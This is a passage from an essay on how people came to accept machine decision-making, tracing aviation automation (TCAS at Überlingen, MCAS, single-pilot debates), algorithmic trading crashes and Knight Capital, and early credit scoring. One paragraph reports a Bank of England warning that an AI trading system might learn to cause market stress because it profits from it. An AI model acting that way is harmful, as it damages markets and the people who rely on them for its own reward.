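
Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes were less likely to rely on it, even if they had also seen it do better than a human. They called this algorithm aversion. In five experiments, participants had to forecast things such as how well applicants to a business school would do as students. They could earn money by relying on either the model or a human forecaster, who was often the participant. Some of them first saw the model's forecasts together with the true results, and they chose the model less often than people who had not seen it at work. This suggests that people don't simply get used to machines, because if they did, they should forgive an occasional mistake by a machine that usually does better than they do.

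This is strong evidence against any theory in which exposure to a machine always makes people trust it. But it is consistent with the experiments on vigilance, because Dietvorst and his colleagues showed participants the errors. A person who supervises a machine has to notice an error before it can lower her trust in the machine, and the flight simulation suggests that a busy supervisor often won't. In many kinds of work, nobody can show her the error either. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

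Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. In human review, a right to make small corrections may similarly help people accept a machine that in practice determines nearly everything.

### Do people change their minds about what a machine may decide?

People can change what they do without changing what they think is right. Reeck and Ariely questioned their 79 participants after the dots task. The 22 who had ended up cheating continuously rated their own behaviour as less ethical than the others rated theirs. When the researchers described continuous cheating in general terms, both groups judged it about equally inappropriate. PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) also reports that participants in the bribery experiments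 acknowledged bribery was wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who has stopped reading what she signs may still believe that a person ought to read it. If so, the norm has survived the change in practice, and her employer could get her reading again by giving her more time per case.

The experiments on machines do not settle this either, because they measured whether people noticed failures or which forecaster they would bet on. People can bet on a model because it is accurate and still think a person should make the final decision. Most of the sessions were also far too short to show how opinions change over years. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people through four weeks of chatbot use, but they studied loneliness and emotional dependence, not whether participants came to think that a machine should have more authority to make decisions.

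A better test would begin before an office introduces the software. Researchers would ask loan officers which applications a person must decide, then ask the same officers again every six months. They would also record how accurate the software was and what the officers knew about its accuracy. Otherwise, if the officers came to accept more automation, the researchers couldn't tell whether they had got used to it or had learned that it worked. Ideally, some offices would introduce the software in small steps and others all at once, and all the officers would get the same information about its accuracy. If only the officers in the gradual offices changed their minds, that would be good evidence that small steps can change the norm itself.

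## How did airline flying become mostly automatic?

Airlines have been delegating parts of flying to automated systems for about a century, far longer than any laboratory experiment could last. On a normal flight today, the autopilot flies from shortly after take-off until shortly before landing, and at a suitably equipped airport it can also land the aircraft. Pilots' unions, manufacturers and regulators argued over several steps in this change and left a good record of what each wanted.

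### Holding a course, then landing in fog

In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd near Paris with his hands in the air while gyroscopes kept his aircraft level. Early autopilots like this worked the controls but took over hardly any decisions. The pilot still chose the heading and altitude and could switch the device off, so people had little to object to.

British government engineers started working on automatic landing in 1945 so that airliners could land in thick fog. A pilot landing by hand has to abandon the approach if the runway isn't visible by a certain height. In June 1965, a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight. The British regulator wanted automatic landings to cause no more than one fatal accident per ten million landings, a stricter standard than pilots were then meeting by hand. The engineers therefore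 had to compare the system with human pilots before passengers could rely on it in fog.

### From five people in the cockpit to two

In the 1950s an airliner could carry a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Better radios and navigation equipment made the navigator and radio operator unnecessary. The fight over the third seat, usually the flight engineer's, lasted much longer. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) trace it to the 1940s in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*.

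In 1948, US regulators ordered airlines to carry a flight engineer on any airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes). The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, had wanted a third crew member, while most manufacturers had opposed one. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of the crew's workload, and in 1967 it approved the Boeing 737 for a crew of two. Some airlines nevertheless flew it with three for years because of union contracts and arbitrators' rulings. *Aviation's Safeguard*, an ALPA publication, states that Boeing itself required three people at first, but this is hard to reconcile with the 1967 approval.

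The dispute reached a crisis when the FAA approved another jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, for two pilots in 1980. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, President Reagan's administration averted a pilots' walkout in March 1981 by agreeing to set up a task force. Its three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. In the 120 days they were given, they held ten days of public hearings and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights.

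ALPA argued that a third person eased the pilots' workload at busy times, watched for other aircraft, and could help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed most of the third person's work, and that someone with little to do could distract the other two. The task force examined 230 accidents to US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980 and found that 74 involved crew error or another crew-related factor.

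| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from passengers hurt by turbulence on Boeing 747s, which had three-person crews. In the crew-related figures, two-person crews did better per departure and three-person crews did better per hour flown, because the aircraft with larger crews made longer flights. McLucas and his colleagues preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports.

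Some evidence also favoured a third crew member. In 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported spotting in time to take evasive action, the third member had seen the other aircraft first. The task force gave these reports little weight because they were voluntary and unverified. It unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third.

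The accident record was good evidence that a third person in the cockpit made no large difference to safety. But it included only 74 crew-related accidents, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. McLucas and colleagues therefore went a little too far in calling aircraft flown by two people "at least as safe."

They also noticed that pilots used to flying with three people tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to two tended to think they were. Habit would explain this, but so would experience, because the second group had seen that two people could manage. The public inquiry, rather than the pilots' opinions, settled the matter, and ALPA lost.

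### Limits the pilot cannot exceed

In the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces, an arrangement called fly-by-wire. In normal operation the computers prevent the pilot from banking the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, loading it beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity, or slowing it down and pitching it up until it stalls, meaning that the wings lose lift. Boeing designed its 777, which entered service in 1995, to let pilots exceed its limits if they push or pull hard enough, though the controls get heavier as they approach one.

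Some pilots objected to Airbus's limits because an emergency might require more than the computers allow. The argument for the limits is that a frightened pilot can pull the stick all the way back to avoid a mountain without having to judge where the stall begins. The manufacturers chose differently and regulators approved both designs, so either choice was consistent with the evidence. Airbus set in advance a limit that a pilot would otherwise have to judge within a few seconds in the air.

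### Two orders over Überlingen

An airliner's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If another aircraft gets too close, TCAS announces "traffic" so the pilots can look for it. If the danger persists, it orders them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend." The pilots then switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. The system makes the decision and the pilots carry it out, which reverses the usual division of labour.

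On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs what happened:

- **50 seconds before the collision:** TCAS announces "traffic" in both cockpits.
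- **43 seconds:** The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly.
- **36 seconds:** TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilot is already starting down, and the Boeing's captain obeys within about two seconds.
- **29 seconds:** The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev.
- **13 seconds:** The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending on a TCAS order. The controller has turned to another aircraft and does not take in the message.
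- **8 seconds:** TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster, but it keeps descending.

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. TCAS can reverse an instruction, but only once the aircraft are at least 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending at almost the same altitude.

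The Boeing was descending at 1,500 feet per minute within 12 seconds of the order. If the Tupolev had reached the same rate of climb as quickly, and both had held that rate for the remaining 24 seconds, they would have passed about 1,200 feet apart.

The rules were unclear about what the Tupolev's crew should do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority." AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* cites an ICAO official as saying that no international standard covered a conflict between TCAS and a controller. The Tupolev operator's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard against collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, points out that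 US rules already put TCAS first, so he thinks Americans who blamed the Russian pilots were unfair.

The German investigators wanted the machine to have priority for two reasons. First, the aircraft were closing at about 700 knots in the dark, and neither crew could judge the other aircraft's altitude by eye. The investigators accepted that a pilot should in principle have the final say, but added that he "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give." Second, each computer's order depends on the other crew following the opposite one, so a pilot who uses his own judgment can make a correct order in the other cockpit fatal.

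Three months after the Überlingen collision, investigators recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS even when a controller told them otherwise, unless obeying was too dangerous. Japan asked for the same change after two of its airliners nearly collided in January 2001, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. ICAO amended its rules in November 2003. Pilots lost their formal freedom to disregard TCAS, and controllers lost the power to override it, but anyone who disagreed could read the new rule and the reasons for it.

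The human safeguards at Überlingen had weakened much less openly. The roster put two controllers on duty at night, but for years management had tolerated one of them going to rest when traffic was light. This is close to what Snook called practical drift. On the night of the collision, the remaining controller was working at two screens while technicians did maintenance that disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him but could not get through.

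After the rule changed, not every pilot followed it immediately. In 2011 a Germanwings airliner and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first, then went back to following the controller.

### What happened to pilots' skills

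Pilots who seldom fly by hand may be poorly prepared when the automation fails, which is Bainbridge's irony of automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

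The study was small and did not follow the same pilots over the years, so it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost. Still, it suggests that hand-flying practice may be the wrong remedy if pilots only practise holding the aircraft steady. Keeping track of the flight is a separate skill that automation makes easy to neglect.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how quickly a crew may need both skills. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and because the computers no longer had reliable speed data, they also stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. The copilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died. The French investigators'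 final report, published in 2012, found that the copilots had received no training in hand-flying at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, so deskilling is only part of the explanation.

The FAA responded to such concerns with advice that airlines were not required to follow. In a 2013 safety alert, it reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path recommended training and regular opportunities to practise.

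### How much safer flying became

Despite these losses, airline flying became much safer. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimated that worldwide one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, or about a fortieth of the earlier risk.

Automation probably accounts for much of the improvement in airline safety, because it flies precisely, does not get tired and can land in weather too poor for a pilot to land manually. But over the same decades, engines became more reliable, radar coverage and forecasting improved, crews learned to challenge each other's mistakes, and investigators found faults that manufacturers then fixed. Newer aircraft usually had several of these improvements, so comparing them with older ones cannot isolate the effect of automation.

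Accident rates had fallen sharply as airlines bought more jets with two-person crews, but in 1981 McLucas and his colleagues expressly declined to claim that one had caused the other. In their figures, the rate of all accidents dropped steeply during the 1970s, while the rate of fatal accidents stayed roughly constant, at less than one per million departures.

### Software the pilots had not heard of

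The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines that changed how it handled when its nose was high. To make it handle more like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the new model without expensive simulator training, and it got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

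In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly triggered the flight-control software MCAS. The crew counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Boeing told airlines about the software only after that crash. In March 2019, MCAS again acted on false sensor data and contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two accidents killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could activate. Pilots also had to train for it in a simulator.

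Pilots didn't know MCAS existed, so they could not have gradually got used to it. Boeing and the FAA had made a deliberate decision, as had the regulators who gave priority to TCAS, but they left out the pilots whose authority they were reducing. A Lion Air pilot could not object to the software beforehand or prepare for its failure. A regulator's approval therefore does not ensure that the people affected by a delegation know about it.

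### One pilot at the controls

The argument over crew size has moved from the third crew member to the second pilot. In 2017 Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to review whether airliners could fly with one pilot at the controls, according to Forbes BiH. In one version of the idea, called extended minimum crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests, and both are present for take-off and landing. In the other, called single-pilot operations, there is only one pilot for the entire flight.

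Airlines would save on pilots' pay and training, and long flights that now need three or four pilots might need fewer. Supporters also point out that little happens during the cruise. Unions see the first version as a route to the second, which the European Cockpit Association, a federation of pilots' unions, has called the industry's next intended step. They are worried about gradual change, but they have said so publicly before the first version has been introduced.

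EASA at first seemed fairly receptive to single-pilot flying. Andrea Boiardi, one of its managers, called flying entire flights with one pilot by 2030 completely unrealistic, but thought solo flying during the cruise might be possible from 2027, according to Az Üzlet's *A légitársaságok már csak egy pilótát akarnak, a repülési hatóság nem*. Early in 2025 the agency became more cautious and decided to study "smart cockpit" technology first. This followed a change of leadership, according to Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor*, which adds that a former head of the agency had openly supported single-pilot flying.

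In June 2025 EASA published the results of a study it had commissioned from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. One part of it, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), examined pilots' workload, awareness and decisions in a simulator, both on normal flights and when equipment failed. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports the study's conclusion that safety equivalent to two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated", even if one pilot flies alone only during the cruise. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the risks today's cockpits could not adequately reduce included a pilot falling ill or asleep and the loss of a colleague who checks for mistakes.

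Pilots falling asleep is a realistic concern. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) describes a union survey of 7,200 European pilots, in which 76.8% reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, but even a much lower figure would matter if nobody else were in the cockpit to notice.

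The Boeing's captain was briefly flying alone at Überlingen, because the copilot had gone to the lavatory less than half a minute before TCAS ordered the descent. The captain obeyed almost at once. But he and the returning copilot did not tell the controller until 23 seconds after the order, partly because the captain had been doing two people's jobs and partly because the radio frequency was busy. One pilot was enough to fly the manoeuvre, though a second might have told the controller sooner.

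EASA also lacks the kind of evidence that settled the 1981 dispute. The American task force had data from more than 14 years and 19 million departures by jets with two-person crews. No airline has a comparable record with one pilot, and none can build that record until regulators allow single-pilot flights. Demonstrations help only a little, because the hard cases are those in which something breaks. FLYER shows an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself, but two pilots had their hands hovering over the controls.

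ALPA, a union with jobs to protect, campaigns to keep two pilots on board at all times. Its *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* cites a poll in which 80% of people wanted two pilots working together. The figure ALPA chose does not measure risk, but it suggests that passengers have not got used to the idea of fewer pilots in the cockpit, despite decades of automation. Airbus was expected to continue its research, according to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025).

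As of October 2026, large airliners still need two pilots. British law requires this, as *Single-pilot airline operations* notes, so the law would have to change before an airline there could fly with one pilot.

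## How did computer programs take over trading decisions?

Buying a share involves three jobs that a machine can do: deciding what to buy, when and at what price; carrying the order to the market (routing); and pairing it with a seller's order (matching). On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), computers took over routing from the 1970s and most matching in the 2000s. Programs began making some decisions to trade in the 1980s. Trading firms often automated first and faced new rules later, whereas aviation regulators usually approved automation before passengers relied on it.

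### The specialist's button

On the NYSE floor, a dealer called a specialist ran trading in each stock. He had a duty to keep prices orderly, if necessary by buying or selling for his own account. In 1976 the exchange introduced DOT, a system that sent small orders to the specialist electronically. Its 1984 successor, SuperDOT, carried orders of up to 2,000 shares. The specialist still executed the trades under both systems.

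The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* attributes this restraint to the floor brokers, traders and specialists who owned the exchange and welcomed technology only if it left their position intact. In 1978 a network linked the NYSE to its rivals, but a teletype machine printed the orders on paper. Bill Lupien, whom the Society credits with the first electronic trade, on the Pacific Coast exchange, recalled that the network could have executed orders automatically but that the NYSE did not want it to.

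NYSE members had incomes to protect, but they also argued that people should make trading decisions. In 1980 the exchange's chairman, William Batten, said its technology respected "the crucial importance of human judgment in making execution decisions." A specialist could recognise a panic and buy shares to slow it, whereas a program that only matches orders would let the price drop. Critics also worried about fairness, for example that large institutions' orders might crowd out those of small investors. That concern was not a reason to keep a human in charge, because a computer can be programmed to put small investors first.

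By the early 1990s computers did most of the processing, but specialists "still had to basically press the button," according to a later account by Larry Harris, an economist at the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). People at the exchange still made the decisions, though much of this was starting to look like review in name only.

### Matching without a floor

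In other markets, computers ranked orders by price and time of arrival and matched them without a dealer. In 1997 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced the E-mini, a contract on the S&P 500 share index that people could trade only electronically.

Two changes in US rules then favoured speed. In 2001 stock markets finished switching prices from fractions of a dollar to cents, which narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, so human dealers earned less on each trade. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which generally stopped a market from executing an order at a worse price than another market was displaying. The rule protected only prices that a computer could accept immediately, so traders could bypass a better price if a specialist had to handle the order by hand. The NYSE merged with an electronic exchange, Archipelago, in 2006 and moved to automatic execution for most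 orders.

The SEC published a proposal and invited comments before making this change. Its rule did not forbid human execution, but made it hard for exchanges to offer it without losing customers. When the NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of Covid-19, trading continued electronically, according to SIFMA (2020), a securities industry association.

### How much trading is automated?

Published figures on automation often measure different things. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) notes that high-frequency trading, in which programs trade within thousandths or millionths of a second, has no legal definition. The table lists the report's estimates beside two figures from the NYSE.

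| Share of trading | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of NYSE volume, twice the normal level | 14 October 1987 | Sales through DOT by index arbitrageurs, who exploit price gaps between shares and futures |
| 90% of NYSE volume | About 1999 | Orders that SuperDOT handled, whoever decided to trade |
| Roughly 55% of US share volume | 2016 estimate | High-frequency trading |
| About 40% of European share volume | 2016 estimate | High-frequency trading |

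The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of who made the decisions, because a person could have chosen every one of those trades. The 55% figure is a better measure, but it leaves out slower programs. If a pension fund manager decides to sell a million shares and a program chooses when to sell them over the afternoon, each makes part of the decision, and no single percentage can measure that division.

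### October 1987

In the 1980s many pension funds bought "portfolio insurance," a strategy in which a computer model calculated how much they should hold in shares at each level of the market. Suppose a fund has $100 million, all in shares, and the market falls 10%. If the model's target is now 70% in shares, the fund has to sell $27 million to cut its holding from $90 million to $63 million. Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market, because that was quicker and cheaper than selling the shares.

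The rule can work for one fund, but when many funds follow it, their sales push prices down, and under the model lower prices require them to sell more. In Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the official inquiry's staff put the value of shares managed this way at $60–90 billion.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, traced the start of the decline to bad trade figures and a proposed tax change the week before. These set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds, and other traders sold because they expected more of it. On 19 October, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, plus futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. Index arbitrageurs spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the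 stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling shares.

The SEC's chairman, Ruder (1988), also blamed institutional selling for the fall at the opening, but he attributed most of the later decline to a lack of buyers and to panic selling, which can happen without computers. The specialists' judgment did not stop the fall. Brady's task force found that some specialists had been slow to respond and that market makers could not keep prices moving smoothly.

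The NYSE at first tried to limit automated trading by asking its members to stop using SuperDOT for index arbitrage until further notice, according to WatersTechnology's *Trading Technology At The Crossroads*. But within 18 months of the crash, the exchange had put its whole floor on electronic order books because specialists needed them to keep up with the volume.

The Brady task force's lasting contribution was the circuit breaker, a trading halt that starts when prices fall by a set amount. The task force argued that a halt would give firms time to settle their debts and buyers time to appear, and would remind investors that they cannot all sell at once. Traders objected that halts could leave them unable to exit their positions. The task force replied that markets had already halted in October 1987, when computers and telephones jammed, and that a planned halt was better.

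Exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988 and first used them on 27 October 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow triggered a 30-minute halt, as the President's Working Group on Financial Markets reported. Because the limit was set in points, it had become far stricter as share prices rose. A 350-point fall was only 4.5% that day, but would have been about 20% just after the 1987 crash. US exchanges now use percentage falls in the S&P 500. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

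### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It could have managed the sale personally or through a broker, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, but it used a program. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account of what followed:

- **2:32 p.m.:** The program starts selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
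- **By 2:45:** It has sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency firms, among the first buyers, have been passing contracts rapidly among themselves.
- **2:45:28:** The E-mini has fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. The exchange's software automatically stops trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33:** Trading resumes and prices soon begin to recover.

The program sold faster when trading volume rose, on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales. But when high-frequency firms resold the same contracts to each other, volume rose without any new long-term buyers. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so a program selling 9% of volume would sell nearly eight times as fast.

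The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in individual securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, so people could still reverse the machines' decisions after they had been carried out.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse by trading before slower traders could, but did not cause it. Safety limits may also have contributed. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) reports that most participants' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far. This protected each firm but left fewer buyers in the market.

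### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million because of old software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out how this happened. Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

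In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that ran the program. The new code reused the on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. When trading opened on 1 August, orders with the setting switched on went to all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

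Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second, while processing 212 customer orders. Its staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but this activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when the company's systems sent them 97 emails mentioning Power Peg. But Knight had not designed these emails as warnings, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior employees saw the unwanted shares piling up, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits that applied and could not stop orders.

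The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement of the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that look erroneous or would take the firm past preset financial limits. Brokers must also review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify them.

The SEC criticized Knight partly because its monitoring tool "relied entirely on human monitoring." In this part of finance, the law had come to require a machine where a firm had relied on a person. The rule also gave the chief executive a role, but this did little good at Knight. He signed a certificate saying only that the firm had "processes" for complying, and did not notice that the wording was wrong.

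### Did the limits make machine trading legitimate?

Regulators added some automatic limits on trading in response to crises. Circuit breakers followed the 1987 crash, and automatic halts for individual stocks followed the Flash Crash. But the SEC had proposed the market access rule in January 2010, months before the Flash Crash, and after Knight's loss it enforced that existing rule.

Some responses also restricted the programs themselves. From 1990 the NYSE limited index arbitrage on days when the Dow moved by 50 points. It relaxed the rule in 1999 and abolished it in 2007. In 2014 the SEC's chair announced plans to require unregistered high-frequency trading firms to register, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014).

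The EU's MiFID II rules, which have applied since January 2018, combine automatic limits with human supervision. They define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details such as whether to place an order, when and at what price, and they exclude systems that only route orders. Firms must test their algorithms, block erroneous orders, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. Firms must also have staff monitoring trading in real time, with alerts no more than five seconds after a problem occurs, which would be enough time for more than 7,000 trades at Knight's average rate.

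The second half of the claim, about legitimacy, seems to reverse cause and effect. Brady's task force called trading across the share and futures markets "an important innovation" in the same report that proposed circuit breakers. Regulators added limits because they already accepted the trading. They also had evidence for accepting it. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some kinds might worsen periods of stress.

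Regulators investigated the failures in public and changed the rules, so this was not normalization of deviance across the market as a whole. After the Flash Crash, some people called for a ban on high-frequency trading. But regulators mostly debated how to limit programs that were already trading, and no one had made a comparable decision beforehand about whether programs should choose trades at all.

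Automatic limits also have risks. The Bank of England found that trading pauses on the Chicago exchange may have worsened the pound's sudden fall in October 2016, according to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*.

### AI systems and the problem of speed

Knight's program followed instructions that its programmers had written, though they had forgotten some of them. An AI system can instead learn a trading strategy from data. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such systems might lead firms to take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, much as the portfolio insurers did. It also warned that a system could learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause such stress. Limiting the size of each firm's orders would not necessarily prevent either problem.

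Going back to human decisions would be difficult because trading now happens faster than people can react. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) examined price crashes that lasted less than 650 milliseconds, too short for anyone to step in. By then the Singapore Exchange claimed to respond to an order in under 90 microseconds, according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). At that speed, an exchange could answer more than 7,000 orders in a row during a 650-millisecond crash.

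A firm that went back to human decisions while its competitors kept their programs would also lose money. Suppose a human dealer offers to sell a share at $20 and news makes it worth $20.10. A program can buy it from her at $20 before she finishes reading the headline. She could protect herself by quoting worse prices, but then customers would go elsewhere. Regulators could slow the whole market, and Kirilenko's team recommends more short pauses. But a pause of a few seconds mainly gives traders time to adjust their programs or switch them off.

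Speed matters much less for other trading decisions. A pension fund that expects to own a company for ten years can let a committee discuss the purchase for a month, even if a program then buys the shares.

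## How did credit scores replace the loan officer's judgment?

Lenders adopted credit scores, numbers that estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, to cut losses and costs. Speed was a minor reason, because applicants could usually wait a few days for an answer. From the 1970s, lenders also wanted protection against charges of prejudice. US law thus came to favour credit scores over human judgment, although many of the people who wrote it had wanted nearly the opposite.

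### Lending by judgment

Before credit scoring, a credit manager read each application and decided whether to lend. He also followed rules of thumb, which the trade called "blackballs," that excluded whole groups. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of Fair Isaac's scorecards, describes complaints about these rules that reached Congress. Mr Brown of New Jersey had a retirement income of over $14,000 a year, $50,000 in securities, an apartment he owned outright and a $50 petrol bill. A bank invited him to apply for a credit card and then turned him down. He believed it did so because he was retired. A Chicago bank withdrew its customers' credit lines when they turned 63.

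### Adding up the points

William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company in 1956. To build a scorecard, their staff collected a lender's old files, separated the good accounts from the bad, and looked for answers that were more common in one group. A paper that the retailer Montgomery Ward gave Congress illustrates the idea. If 90% of good accounts and 20% of bad ones belonged to homeowners, learning that an applicant owned a home would multiply her odds of repaying by 4.5 (90 divided by 20). If 60% of each group were men, an applicant's sex would not help predict repayment.

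The table applies a sample scorecard that Fair Isaac printed in a 1977 newsletter to an invented applicant.

| Question | Her answer | Points | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 6 | 38 | 52 |
| Finance company loans | None | 22 | 22 |
| Department store accounts | One | 15 | 26 |
| Years at address | 2 | 30 | 42 |
| Bank accounts | Checking only | 28 | 34 |
| Total income | $800 | 47 | 59 |
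| Worst credit bureau rating | One bad mark | −13 | 16 |
| Credit inquiries in six months | One | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **177** | **261** |

If the lender's cut-off is 180, it refuses her. If she also had a savings account, she would score 183 and get the loan despite the bad mark. A blackball rule would have refused her for that mark alone. Suppose the lender earns $50 on each loan that is repaid and loses $500 on each default. It breaks even when ten customers repay for each one who defaults, so it sets the cut-off at the score where past customers repaid at that ratio.

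Some of the points on the sample card look strange. An applicant gets 35 points for less than a year in a job but only 30 for one to four and a half years, and one who leaves the income question blank gets the same 59 points as someone in the top income bracket. The points summarise the outcomes in old loan files, and they can be used without anyone knowing why those outcomes occurred.

### Fifty letters and one reply

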